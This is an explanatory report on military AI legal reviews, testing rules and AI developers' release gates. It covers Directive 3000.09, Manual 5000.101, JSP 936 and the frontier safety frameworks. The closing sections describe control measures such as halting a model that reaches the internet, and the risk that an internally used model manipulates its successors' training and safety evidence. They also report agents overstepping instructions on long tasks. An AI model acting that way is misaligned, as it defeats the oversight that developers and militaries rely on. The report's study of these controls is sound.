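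Decision-support software recommends targets or actions and leaves the attack to people. Buchan thinks such software needs a legal review if it feeds information into targeting, because that makes it a means of warfare.

His examples are three systems Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. By his account, people make the final decision in each case, but the software still directly affects Israel's ability to attack. (Israel is not bound by Article 36, so his argument is about how to classify such software.) A program that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not count.

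Buchan would require the review of Where's Daddy? to warn commanders that attacking people at home creates a clear risk of excessive civilian harm. Commanders would have to assess that harm before each attack and consider waiting until fewer civilians were nearby.

The United States could reach a different answer because it reviews weapons and weapon systems but not other means of warfare. A targeting sensor inside a missile is part of the weapon, but a program at headquarters that suggests people to target may not be, even if its mistakes cause far more deaths.

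Goussac and Liivoja favour a functional approach, proposed by the lawyer Damian Copeland, over relying on the software's legal category. The reviewer looks at what the software does and whether international law regulates that function. This seems sensible, because if an analyst accepts most recommendations after a quick look, the software has a good deal of influence over who gets killed, whatever its legal classification.

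### The senior review under Directive 3000.09

A legal reviewer applies existing law and cannot decide how involved humans ought to be. Senior Pentagon officials conduct a separate policy review for certain autonomous weapons.

The rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator," even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An instruction to engage any tank of a given model is too general to count as selecting a target.

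Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which begins at Milestone B for a major programme, and three must approve it again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

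| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls and the training allow this |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon will keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask an operator; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate criterion |
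| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Operators | No separate criterion | Training is adequate, and the controls are clear, including how to switch functions off |
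| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow DOD's principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Because legal review is only one of the criteria, the officials can turn down a perfectly lawful weapon. Four kinds of system do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
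- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only by targeting equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, would usually be exempt under this list, but it would still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not cover mines or autonomous cyber tools.

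CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". That is still true of the 2023 text, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". This could mean judgment about where and when to release a weapon rather than about each target.

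In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the directive's separate requirement for a legal review.

Little public evidence shows how strict the senior review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). That could mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that officials had granted waivers. By October 2023 the Pentagon was declining to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

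### The rewrite, S. 4697 and the dispute over definitions

In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version, so the criteria and exemptions above may be out of date.

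Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. In his letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how it would balance rapid adoption with guarding against enemies who manipulate autonomous weapons to kill civilians or friendly troops.

Three days after the memorandum, Senator Adam Schiff introduced S. 4697, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026). It would put a modified version of the senior review into law. A designated commander would have "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. Defensive systems would lose their exemption if they covered densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure, and officials would have to certify that such systems could distinguish military targets from civilians there. The bill's section on reviews contains no waiver for urgent need.

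The bill also defines autonomy more broadly. The directive covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets by themselves, while the bill covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the "or", a homing missile might count as autonomous under the bill even though a pilot chose its target, since it engages that target without further help. The missile would also fit the bill's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the bill exempts those only if they have no "capability to function as an autonomous weapon system". Read literally, the bill could therefore require three senior officials to approve a great many ordinary guided missiles, though Schiff may not have intended this.

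In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap and calls for an update to the existing definitions. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never been clearly defined either.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy act, finished on 10 June, largely followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed rather than Schiff's. The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it simply by reissuing the directive. It would also have operational testers check that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies, in a year when the Pentagon's budget request cut the testers' funding by two-thirds. The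 House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, telling it only to update its policy. Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate language.

### When a modified weapon is legally new

Article 36 applies to new weapons, but the protocol does not define "new". Most governments and lawyers who have addressed the question agree that some modifications make a weapon new, but they disagree about which ones.

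Buchan would require another review after a material change, such as modifying defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. He would also require a review when the state's legal obligations change, for example when it joins a new treaty, even if the weapon is unchanged.

Australia's guide to legal reviews, which Buchan cites, goes further and provides for reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require this, because a weapon that has not materially changed is not new. His reading fits the wording of Article 36 better. Australia's approach may still be safer for software, since people sometimes learn only by checking that a change was material.

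The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations, distinguishes significant changes from minor ones that don't affect operations. Vestner and Borgesano suggest using the same distinction for AI, though they concede the boundary is hard to define.

### Tyres on tanks

It can be hard to tell whether a change to a weapon requires a new legal review. At a symposium in May 2025, military lawyers and technical experts discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognise them as military targets. Engineers can retrain the recognition software, perhaps within hours. McKee and Colclough ask whether the retrained weapon needs a new review.

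The weapon is still supposed to attack tanks, but its mistakes may have changed. Software trained on pictures of tanks covered in tyres could learn to associate tyres with tanks, and then select lorries carrying tyres or farm buildings with tyres stacked against them. It could also become better at finding tanks without making any new mistakes. Nobody can tell which has happened from what the engineers intended, so someone has to test the software.

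The answer also depends on which rule the reviewer applies.

| Rule or proposal | What requires a new review | Likely result for the retrained software |
|---|---|---|
| Army regulation on legal reviews | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Depends on whether tests show new kinds of mistakes |
| Buchan's reading of Article 36 | A material change | Probably none needed if the weapon still attacks only tanks, with similar error rates |
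| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | A significant change, but not a minor one without operational effects | Arguably needed, since the weapon now attacks tanks it used to miss |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Algorithms, missions, environments, targets or enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval | Depends on how broadly officials worded that approval |
| S. 4697, senior review | A material difference in any of the same features | More likely, because the algorithm and the enemy's countermeasure have both changed |

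Under the directive, officials must verify before fielding a weapon that engineers can reprogram it quickly, but a substantial change may then need two rounds of senior approval. An approval worded broadly enough to cover, for example, retraining against new camouflage would avoid the delay, but officials would then be approving versions of the software that don't exist yet.

### Central, delegated and advance approval

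The Army currently sends legal reviews to its National Security Law Division. Central reviewers can build expertise, consult engineers and treat similar weapons consistently. McKee and Colclough consider the division a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest a review board within the division that could move urgent cases ahead of others, with AI helping to sort them. That might shorten the wait, but in the tyre scenario even a few days' delay could let many tanks through.

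The Army could instead let a brigade's lawyer do a preliminary review, or let a theatre commander's legal staff decide, and have the central division look at the weapon later. Local lawyers would know at once that the enemy had changed its camouflage. Vestner and Borgesano cite Germany, which reviews cyber tools while it plans operations, as a possible model.

Buchan accepts that a commander with a legal adviser may conduct an Article 36 review, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge, access to experts or grasp of all the relevant law needed to review a weapon that uses complex AI. They might not know whether new software was safe to use. The German model also suits a cyber tool built for one operation better than recognition software for a whole front, where one lawyer's mistake would affect every brigade that installed the same update.

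McKee and Colclough also suggest that the central division review the base system and theatre lawyers review modifications. The division could extend this by approving a whole class of changes in advance. For the tank weapon, it might allow engineers to retrain the software on new images of enemy armoured vehicles if the target types and area of use stayed the same. The new version would also have to make no more mistakes about civilian vehicles than the old one on test cases withheld from the developer. Any other change would go back to the central division.

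This looks like the best option for retraining within hours, because the lawyers do most of their work before the emergency. It still depends on having a good test ready. A test set with no tyre lorries would not reveal that the new software attacks them, and the enemy may think of disguises that the testers haven't. McKee and Colclough give no trial results for their proposals, so it is not yet clear how often a class of changes defined in advance would cover the changes engineers need to make.

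### Weapons that learn in the field

Retraining produces a specific version that a lawyer can approve or reject, but a weapon that learns during operations might change its behaviour without an update. Many writers therefore favour repeated reviews in the field, though legal scholars argued in 2023 that these reviews are lawful only within limits.

The argument starts from the preventive purpose of Article 36. If a weapon learns a new behaviour on Monday and a lawyer reviews it on Friday, the weapon may already have been used in combat for four days in a way nobody approved. Each review must therefore cover the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. For most complex systems, this means developers have to restrict what the weapon can learn, because no lawyer could foresee everything an unrestricted one might do.

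Some learning could continue without another review. A weapon might learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank, which would help it do the same job without increasing the risk to civilians. If it learned to fire when civilians were closer than the original reviewer had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it also destroyed more tanks.

Reviewing weapons that keep learning is even harder when there are many of them. If each unit learns from its own experience, a hundred weapons that started out identical could all come to behave differently, and the lawyers would need timely access to each one during a war.

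## How have military tests been adapted to machine learning and autonomy?

Machine learning produces software with rules derived from examples. Testers can read the rules in ordinary software, but they usually can't make much sense of the millions of numbers in a trained model, so they rely heavily on running it on test cases. The choice of those cases is therefore very important.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out the US Department of Defense's procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labelled with the right answer, such as aerial images marked "truck" or "no truck".

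### Four sets of data

Under the manual, each programme needs a plan for four sets of data.

| Data | Use | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Yes |
| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the trained model on the same examples | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers measure how well the model is likely to perform in operations | No |

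The third set lets developers and testers check each other's results, but scores on it can overstate how well the model performs. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a truck recogniser and submits the one with the best score on the shared images. Part of that version's lead is probably luck with those images. An independent test set is one that testers withhold from the developer, so the developer can't fit the model to it, even by accident.

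The independent set must not contain any example from the other three. It must also represent real operations, including familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and faulty inputs. For the truck recogniser, unfamiliar cases might include burnt-out trucks and trucks under snow, and faulty inputs might include images from a camera with a cracked lens. The programme manager appoints a trusted agent to help the testers build and maintain the test data.

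Testers also need access to the training data to check that none of their test images are in it. Under the manual, they therefore help the programme manager write this access into the contract.

An independent test set can become less reliable with repeated use. If testers report a score after every trial and the developer retrains the model each time, the developer gradually learns which changes raise the score on the hidden images. The manual calls for adding to the set over time, mainly to cover more operating conditions, but new images also help with this problem.

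### Testing the model, then the whole system

Testers can start with the model by itself. They may measure its errors, attack it with misleading inputs, and check for bias and instability. Repeating the same training on the same data can produce models that behave differently, so a good result applies only to the trained version that was tested, not to every model trained the same way.

Under the manual, operational testers "may" run the listed tests on the model alone, but they "must" test it inside the complete system, which can reveal other problems. For example, engineers may have to compress a truck recogniser to fit a drone's small computer, and the smaller version may miss trucks that the original found. The drone's camera may shake, or another program may treat every "probable truck" as a certain one.

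Testers also examine what happens after a mistake. If a drone misses a truck, the error hardly matters in a traffic survey but could be fatal when the drone is scouting ahead of a convoy. Survivability and lethality tests must include attacks on the AI, such as corrupting its training data or disguising objects so it misclassifies them.

The manual requires test strategies to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, but each programme's requirements determine the passing scores.

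### How a good test result can mislead

Suppose developers test a recogniser on 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a vehicle. It finds the vehicle in 90 of those and raises a false alarm on 45 of the other 900.

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the model finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 90 out of 135, or 67%.

In the field, only 1% of images contain a vehicle. This changes the result, as with the tanks and lorries on the supply road, even if the recogniser still finds 90% of the vehicles and falsely flags 5% of the empty images.

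| | Test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Images with a vehicle | 100 | 100 |
| Vehicles found | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 45 | 495 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy (all images classified correctly) | 94.5% | 95% |

The share of the model's reports that are correct falls from two in three in the test to fewer than one in six in the field. Its accuracy rises slightly, because more of the images are empty and empty images are easy to get right. A program that never reported a vehicle would be 99% accurate in the field. To get precision back to 67% without missing more vehicles, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%.

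The developers had good reason to use so many images with vehicles, because a realistic sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten. If the recogniser found nine of them, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. Testers can instead measure error rates on a sample with plenty of vehicles, then recalculate precision for the proportion they expect in the field.

That calculation still depends on the error rates staying the same in the new area, and they may not if the area is full of sheds that look like trucks from above. Testing on images withheld from the developer's own collection wouldn't reveal this problem, because those images would show the same places and contain the same proportion of vehicles. A test set therefore has to be realistic as well as secret.

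### Testing people and machines together

Whether 15% precision is acceptable depends on what people do with the alarms. An analyst might patiently check all 585 reports and find 90 vehicles, or might get tired and start ignoring the alarms.

Operational testers must evaluate the users along with the machine. Under the manual, they examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it can handle. They also check whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

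On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification criteria were too broad, and the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The operators had about a minute to decide. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on general threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the operators had waited.

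On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate could kill people, for the same reason that precision drops sharply in the recogniser example.

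Patriot used programmed rules rather than machine learning, but both kinds of system should be tested together with their crews. Separate tests could show that the radar and software detect missiles reliably and that the crew follows procedure quickly, but they wouldn't reveal that a fast, obedient crew is dangerous when the classification is wrong. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, so requiring human approval alone wouldn't have prevented it.

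A better test would put a trained crew at the console for a whole shift, with hundreds of friendly aircraft and very few real missiles. Testers would insert a few false classifications and record how often the crew refused to fire. The real missiles would be necessary because a crew that never fires would otherwise get a perfect score.

### What the Project Maven figures show

Project Maven is the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery with AI. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported that human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven.

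Bloomberg gave these percentages without describing the test, so it is unclear whether the analysts and the software saw the same images, how many images contained tanks, how long the analysts had, or how often either reported a tank that wasn't there. False alarms matter because software that found 60% of tanks could be very useful if it raised none, but might not be if it raised ten for every tank.

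The comparison also leaves out the analyst who normally checks Maven's output. If the analyst's misses were independent of the software's, the two together would find about 94% of the tanks. The real figure is probably lower, since a well-hidden tank is hard for both to detect. An analyst who relied too much on the software could do worse than one working alone.

These results are from 2024 and are weak evidence of how the current software performs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes Maven as helping commands locate objects and directing analysts to unusual activity in near real time. Bloomberg's comparison of Maven's accuracy with that of analysts seems to be the most recent one available to the public.

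### Monitoring and reversion after fielding

A model can get worse after fielding even if nobody changes it. The enemy might repaint its trucks, or a drone unit might move from desert to forest. Testers call this data drift, meaning that the inputs have moved away from the data used to train and test the model.

The manual requires test organisations to keep helping the armed forces detect drift promptly and to support measures such as automatic alerts and ways to disengage the system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme manager must decide in advance what would trigger new tests.

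Drift can be hard to see. Analysts notice false alarms because they look at them, but a missed truck usually leaves no record. To find missed objects, someone has to check a sample of the images that the model marked as empty, and a unit in combat may not have time to do that.

Reverting to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if the enemy has changed its camouflage, because the earlier version may not have been trained on the new pattern either. The safer mode might then be to send every image to an analyst.

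### The exclusion of generative AI

The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for the results of its choices, and generative AI produces new material such as text, images or code. The Pentagon plans to update the manual when test procedures for these types of AI mature.

Both are harder to test than a recogniser. An image either contains a truck or doesn't, so testers can compare each answer with a label. If someone asks a language model to plan a supply route, there may be hundreds of acceptable answers and thousands of subtly bad ones. (The manual does tell testers to consider "hallucinations", or made-up output, even though it excludes the type of AI best known for them.)

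The exclusion was still in place in July 2026 and probably still stands in December. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list from the Department of War (as the Pentagon now calls itself), shows the manual with its original date and no changes. The list's newest entry is dated 10 July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records no new guidance on testing AI after February 2025, but it is weaker evidence because it omits a guidebook on autonomous systems that the Pentagon published in September 2025.

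GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI tools, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August, the Pentagon approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Security testing can show whether a tool leaks data, but not whether an officer will notice when it summarizes a regulation incorrectly.

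None of this necessarily breaks the rules. The Pentagon's general requirements for operational testing still apply to systems that the manual excludes, and an office chatbot may not need an operational test.

The exclusion matters more for AI that helps run military operations. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", according to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. These agents seem likely to run on generative models. If they do, the department's main manual for operational testing of AI doesn't cover how to test them, though classified procedures may exist.

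### The two developmental guidebooks

The Pentagon has also published two guidebooks on developmental testing. They contain advice rather than binding rules.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) starts from the problem that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in input can change their output a great deal, and the output depends on the training data in complicated ways. A good result on one image is therefore weak evidence of how a component will perform on a slightly different image.

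Its main recommendation is to bring testers in early, since developers retrain and adjust a model from the start. Testers should make sure each requirement can be tested in practice. "Recognises vehicles reliably" is too vague, for example, but testers can work with a required recall and false-alarm rate for specific vehicles, distances and weather. Their results should also influence how the armed forces plan to use the system. If the recogniser fails at night, the unit could decide early to use it only by day.

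The guidebook recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has some property, such as never ordering a drone to fly below a set height. A proof can cover every input within its assumptions, whereas a test covers only the inputs tried. But it is easier to prove that software obeys a height limit than that it recognizes trucks correctly, because "looks like a truck" has no simple mathematical definition.

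The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), from September, covers military systems that act physically, such as uncrewed boats. Without an operator in continuous control, much of the responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The guidebook recommends repeated rounds of testing that combine simulation with live trials, along with several more specific methods:

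- Adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail.
- Cognitive instrumentation, which records what the system perceived and how it chose an action, so that testers can tell a good decision from a lucky one.
- Runtime assurance, in which a simpler, well-tested program watches the complex one and takes over if it is about to cross a safety limit.
- Task-based certification, in which testers approve the system for particular tasks, rather as an instructor signs off a trainee pilot's skills.

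Runtime assurance seems especially useful because it doesn't require testers to foresee every mistake. An uncrewed boat might choose a bad route for a reason nobody predicted, and the simpler program could still stop it from hitting another ship. But runtime assurance can only enforce limits that engineers can specify and sensors can measure. A rule against going within 200 metres of another vessel is much easier to enforce than a rule against provoking the other navy.

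An AI agent that works only on computers falls outside most of this guidance. The February guidebook leaves generative AI to a future edition, and the September one excludes business systems and decision aids that don't act physically. An agent that reads intelligence reports and drafts orders could therefore fall outside both guidebooks and the manual, even though its mistakes could send a unit to the wrong place.

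### How British rules differ

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers nearly every kind of AI, including language models in personnel work and reinforcement learning in command and control. It excludes common office tools when the risk from their output is low.

| Subject | Manual 5000.101 | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Procedures for operational and live-weapon testing | Rules for the whole life of an AI system, including ethics and staff training |
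| Generative AI and reinforcement learning | Outside the manual until procedures mature | Covered, apart from low-risk office tools |
| Independent evidence | Testers use data that the developer has never had | A separate team verifies the model with its own data |
| Approval | Left to general acquisition rules, with senior review of some autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 | The level of approval rises with the remaining ethical risk |
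| After fielding | Detect drift and be able to return to an earlier version or safer mode | Monitor performance and surroundings, and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |

Under JSP 936, a major organisation within the ministry, such as one of the services, can oversee a project with minor or moderate ethical risk. Major risks go to defence-wide committees. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The rating depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, after allowing for safeguards. Overestimating the safeguards therefore lowers the rating and can send the decision to too junior an official.

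The British rules allow AI to replace a person or an older system on the argument that the risk is no greater than before. Figures such as Maven's 60% and 84% may not be enough to support that argument, because total error rates can hide a change in who gets hurt. For example, a route planner that had fewer accidents than human planners could still be worse if its accidents happened near schools.

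JSP 936 is broader than the American manual, which leaves a visible gap in testing generative AI, but it gives teams duties they may not yet know how to carry out. Britain's Ministry of Defence calls the publication an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't yet comply must understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

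Contracts are another weakness. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* argues that the duties to monitor AI and recheck it after changes have not yet become concrete contract terms.

### What the adapted tests still assume

Richard and colleagues examined 240 testing practices from 26 American, British and NATO documents and identified eight assumptions behind them. Testers assume, for example, that they can describe the range of possible behaviour in advance, that a system will behave similarly when they repeat a test, and that its connections to other systems are fixed. They also assume that results for separate parts still hold after engineers combine them, and that an operator can supervise the whole system.

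These assumptions are fairly reasonable for a truck recogniser. It takes an image and gives an answer, and it stays the same until someone updates it. Testers can try it on a good sample of images and estimate how well it will do on similar ones.

One of the paper's scenarios involves an agent that tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. It decides which radars and other sensors to query, and it carries information over from one watch to the next. A mistake on Monday could affect which sensors it queries on Tuesday, and the missing readings could then make the mistake look correct. Testing the agent on a fixed set of sensor readings would miss this, because in service it helps choose which readings it receives.

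The researchers conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim that such an agent is safe or effective. They think testers may be able to support narrower claims as the methods mature, such as claims about how the agent performs on a defined mission, how much its results vary between runs, and whether software limits reliably stop forbidden actions. Some of the evidence would have to come from monitoring the agent in service, so the decision to field it would need regular renewal.

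This conclusion comes mainly from reasoning about how agents work. Richard and colleagues didn't test any agents. They relied mostly on public documents, so military testers may already have better methods than the paper describes. But the naval example requires only an agent that remembers things and chooses its own sources, which commercial agents already do.

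## What gates do AI developers already use?

Companies that build general-purpose agents have their own gates, but each company usually writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. In defence, different organisations do these jobs. The companies' gates also mostly cover the model, while customers largely decide what agents built on it may do.

### From training to general release

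OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the path of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, OpenAI trains the model and tests unfinished versions. It does the training offline, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they automatically stop the work. When staff order a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

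In internal deployment, the company's staff use the model for their work. At this stage, OpenAI closely monitors what the model does and tests its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended and responds to human oversight.

Outside testers can be involved before or after this. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test a forthcoming model called Astra. In November it announced a pilot in which the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models and monitoring from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

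External deployment often starts with a limited release to selected users. The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over about nine months, starting with the smallest version. After general release, the developer keeps monitoring for misuse and can restrict or cut off individual accounts.

The stages of AI development overlap much more than those of a weapon programme. OpenAI was already training later versions of Astra when it announced the release of the first, and staff may use a model for months while engineers are still changing it.

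### Three company frameworks

Several companies have published frameworks that specify which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many of these frameworks shared in 2025. They included testing during training and before and after deployment, and a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appeared before the safeguards for it were ready. Anthropic has since made that commitment much narrower.

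The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
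| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any much more capable model | Capability tests, then evidence that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Early-warning tests, then a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Governance bodies inside Google |
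| Main exception | No promise to meet its own recommendations for the industry if rivals do not | May relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model | Adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same |

All three companies make the final decision themselves, and all three leave room to change course because of what a competitor does.

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to define a trigger. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew ninefold in a year,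 it would have to grow 81-fold.

In July, Anthropic addressed the case where AI does most of the research but progress stays at its old speed because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration. A company could therefore depend almost completely on AI researchers and still be below the threshold, provided that the AI could not yet replace the whole staff.

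Anthropic's Risk Reports cover the models in use on a given date, the safeguards around them and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. They do not accompany each release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals create much the same risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

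A Risk Report requires outside review only if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were closer to an ordinary gate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay highly capable models only when it has a clear lead over every competitor or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards. In the second case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

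Neither situation covers a close race against one careless rival, which is probably when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but argues that if careful developers stopped alone, the careless ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument about total risk is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell from a test result whether Anthropic will pause.

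OpenAI's triggers are more specific. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. A model with High capability must have safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability must also have them during development.

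The requirement for safeguards is vaguer. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that it barely specifies how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. The critique concludes that without this, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

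OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it still applied the existing thresholds to Astra in September.

Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels. In 2025, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, since such models could be dangerous even if customers never use them.

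### Why internal deployment matters

Before a model is released to the public, staff may use it to write the company's code, run experiments and help train the next model. Anthropic points out in its policy that such a model could have the opportunity to manipulate its successors' training and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A gate at public release would come too late to prevent this.

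Anthropic's reporting rules partly cover the problem. A Risk Report must include any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but the model could have been in use for some time before the company reached that conclusion. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, but outsiders learn the reasons afterwards.

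In one limited release of this kind, OpenAI gave a model trained to work on long tasks only to some users inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then failed in ways that tests before deployment had not captured, and the company paused access.

Long tasks give a model more chances to do something unwanted. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions once in every 10,000 steps, and each step is independent. It would overstep them in about 0.1% of ten-step tasks, but in about 39% of 5,000-step tasks. A test made up of short tasks could easily miss the problem.

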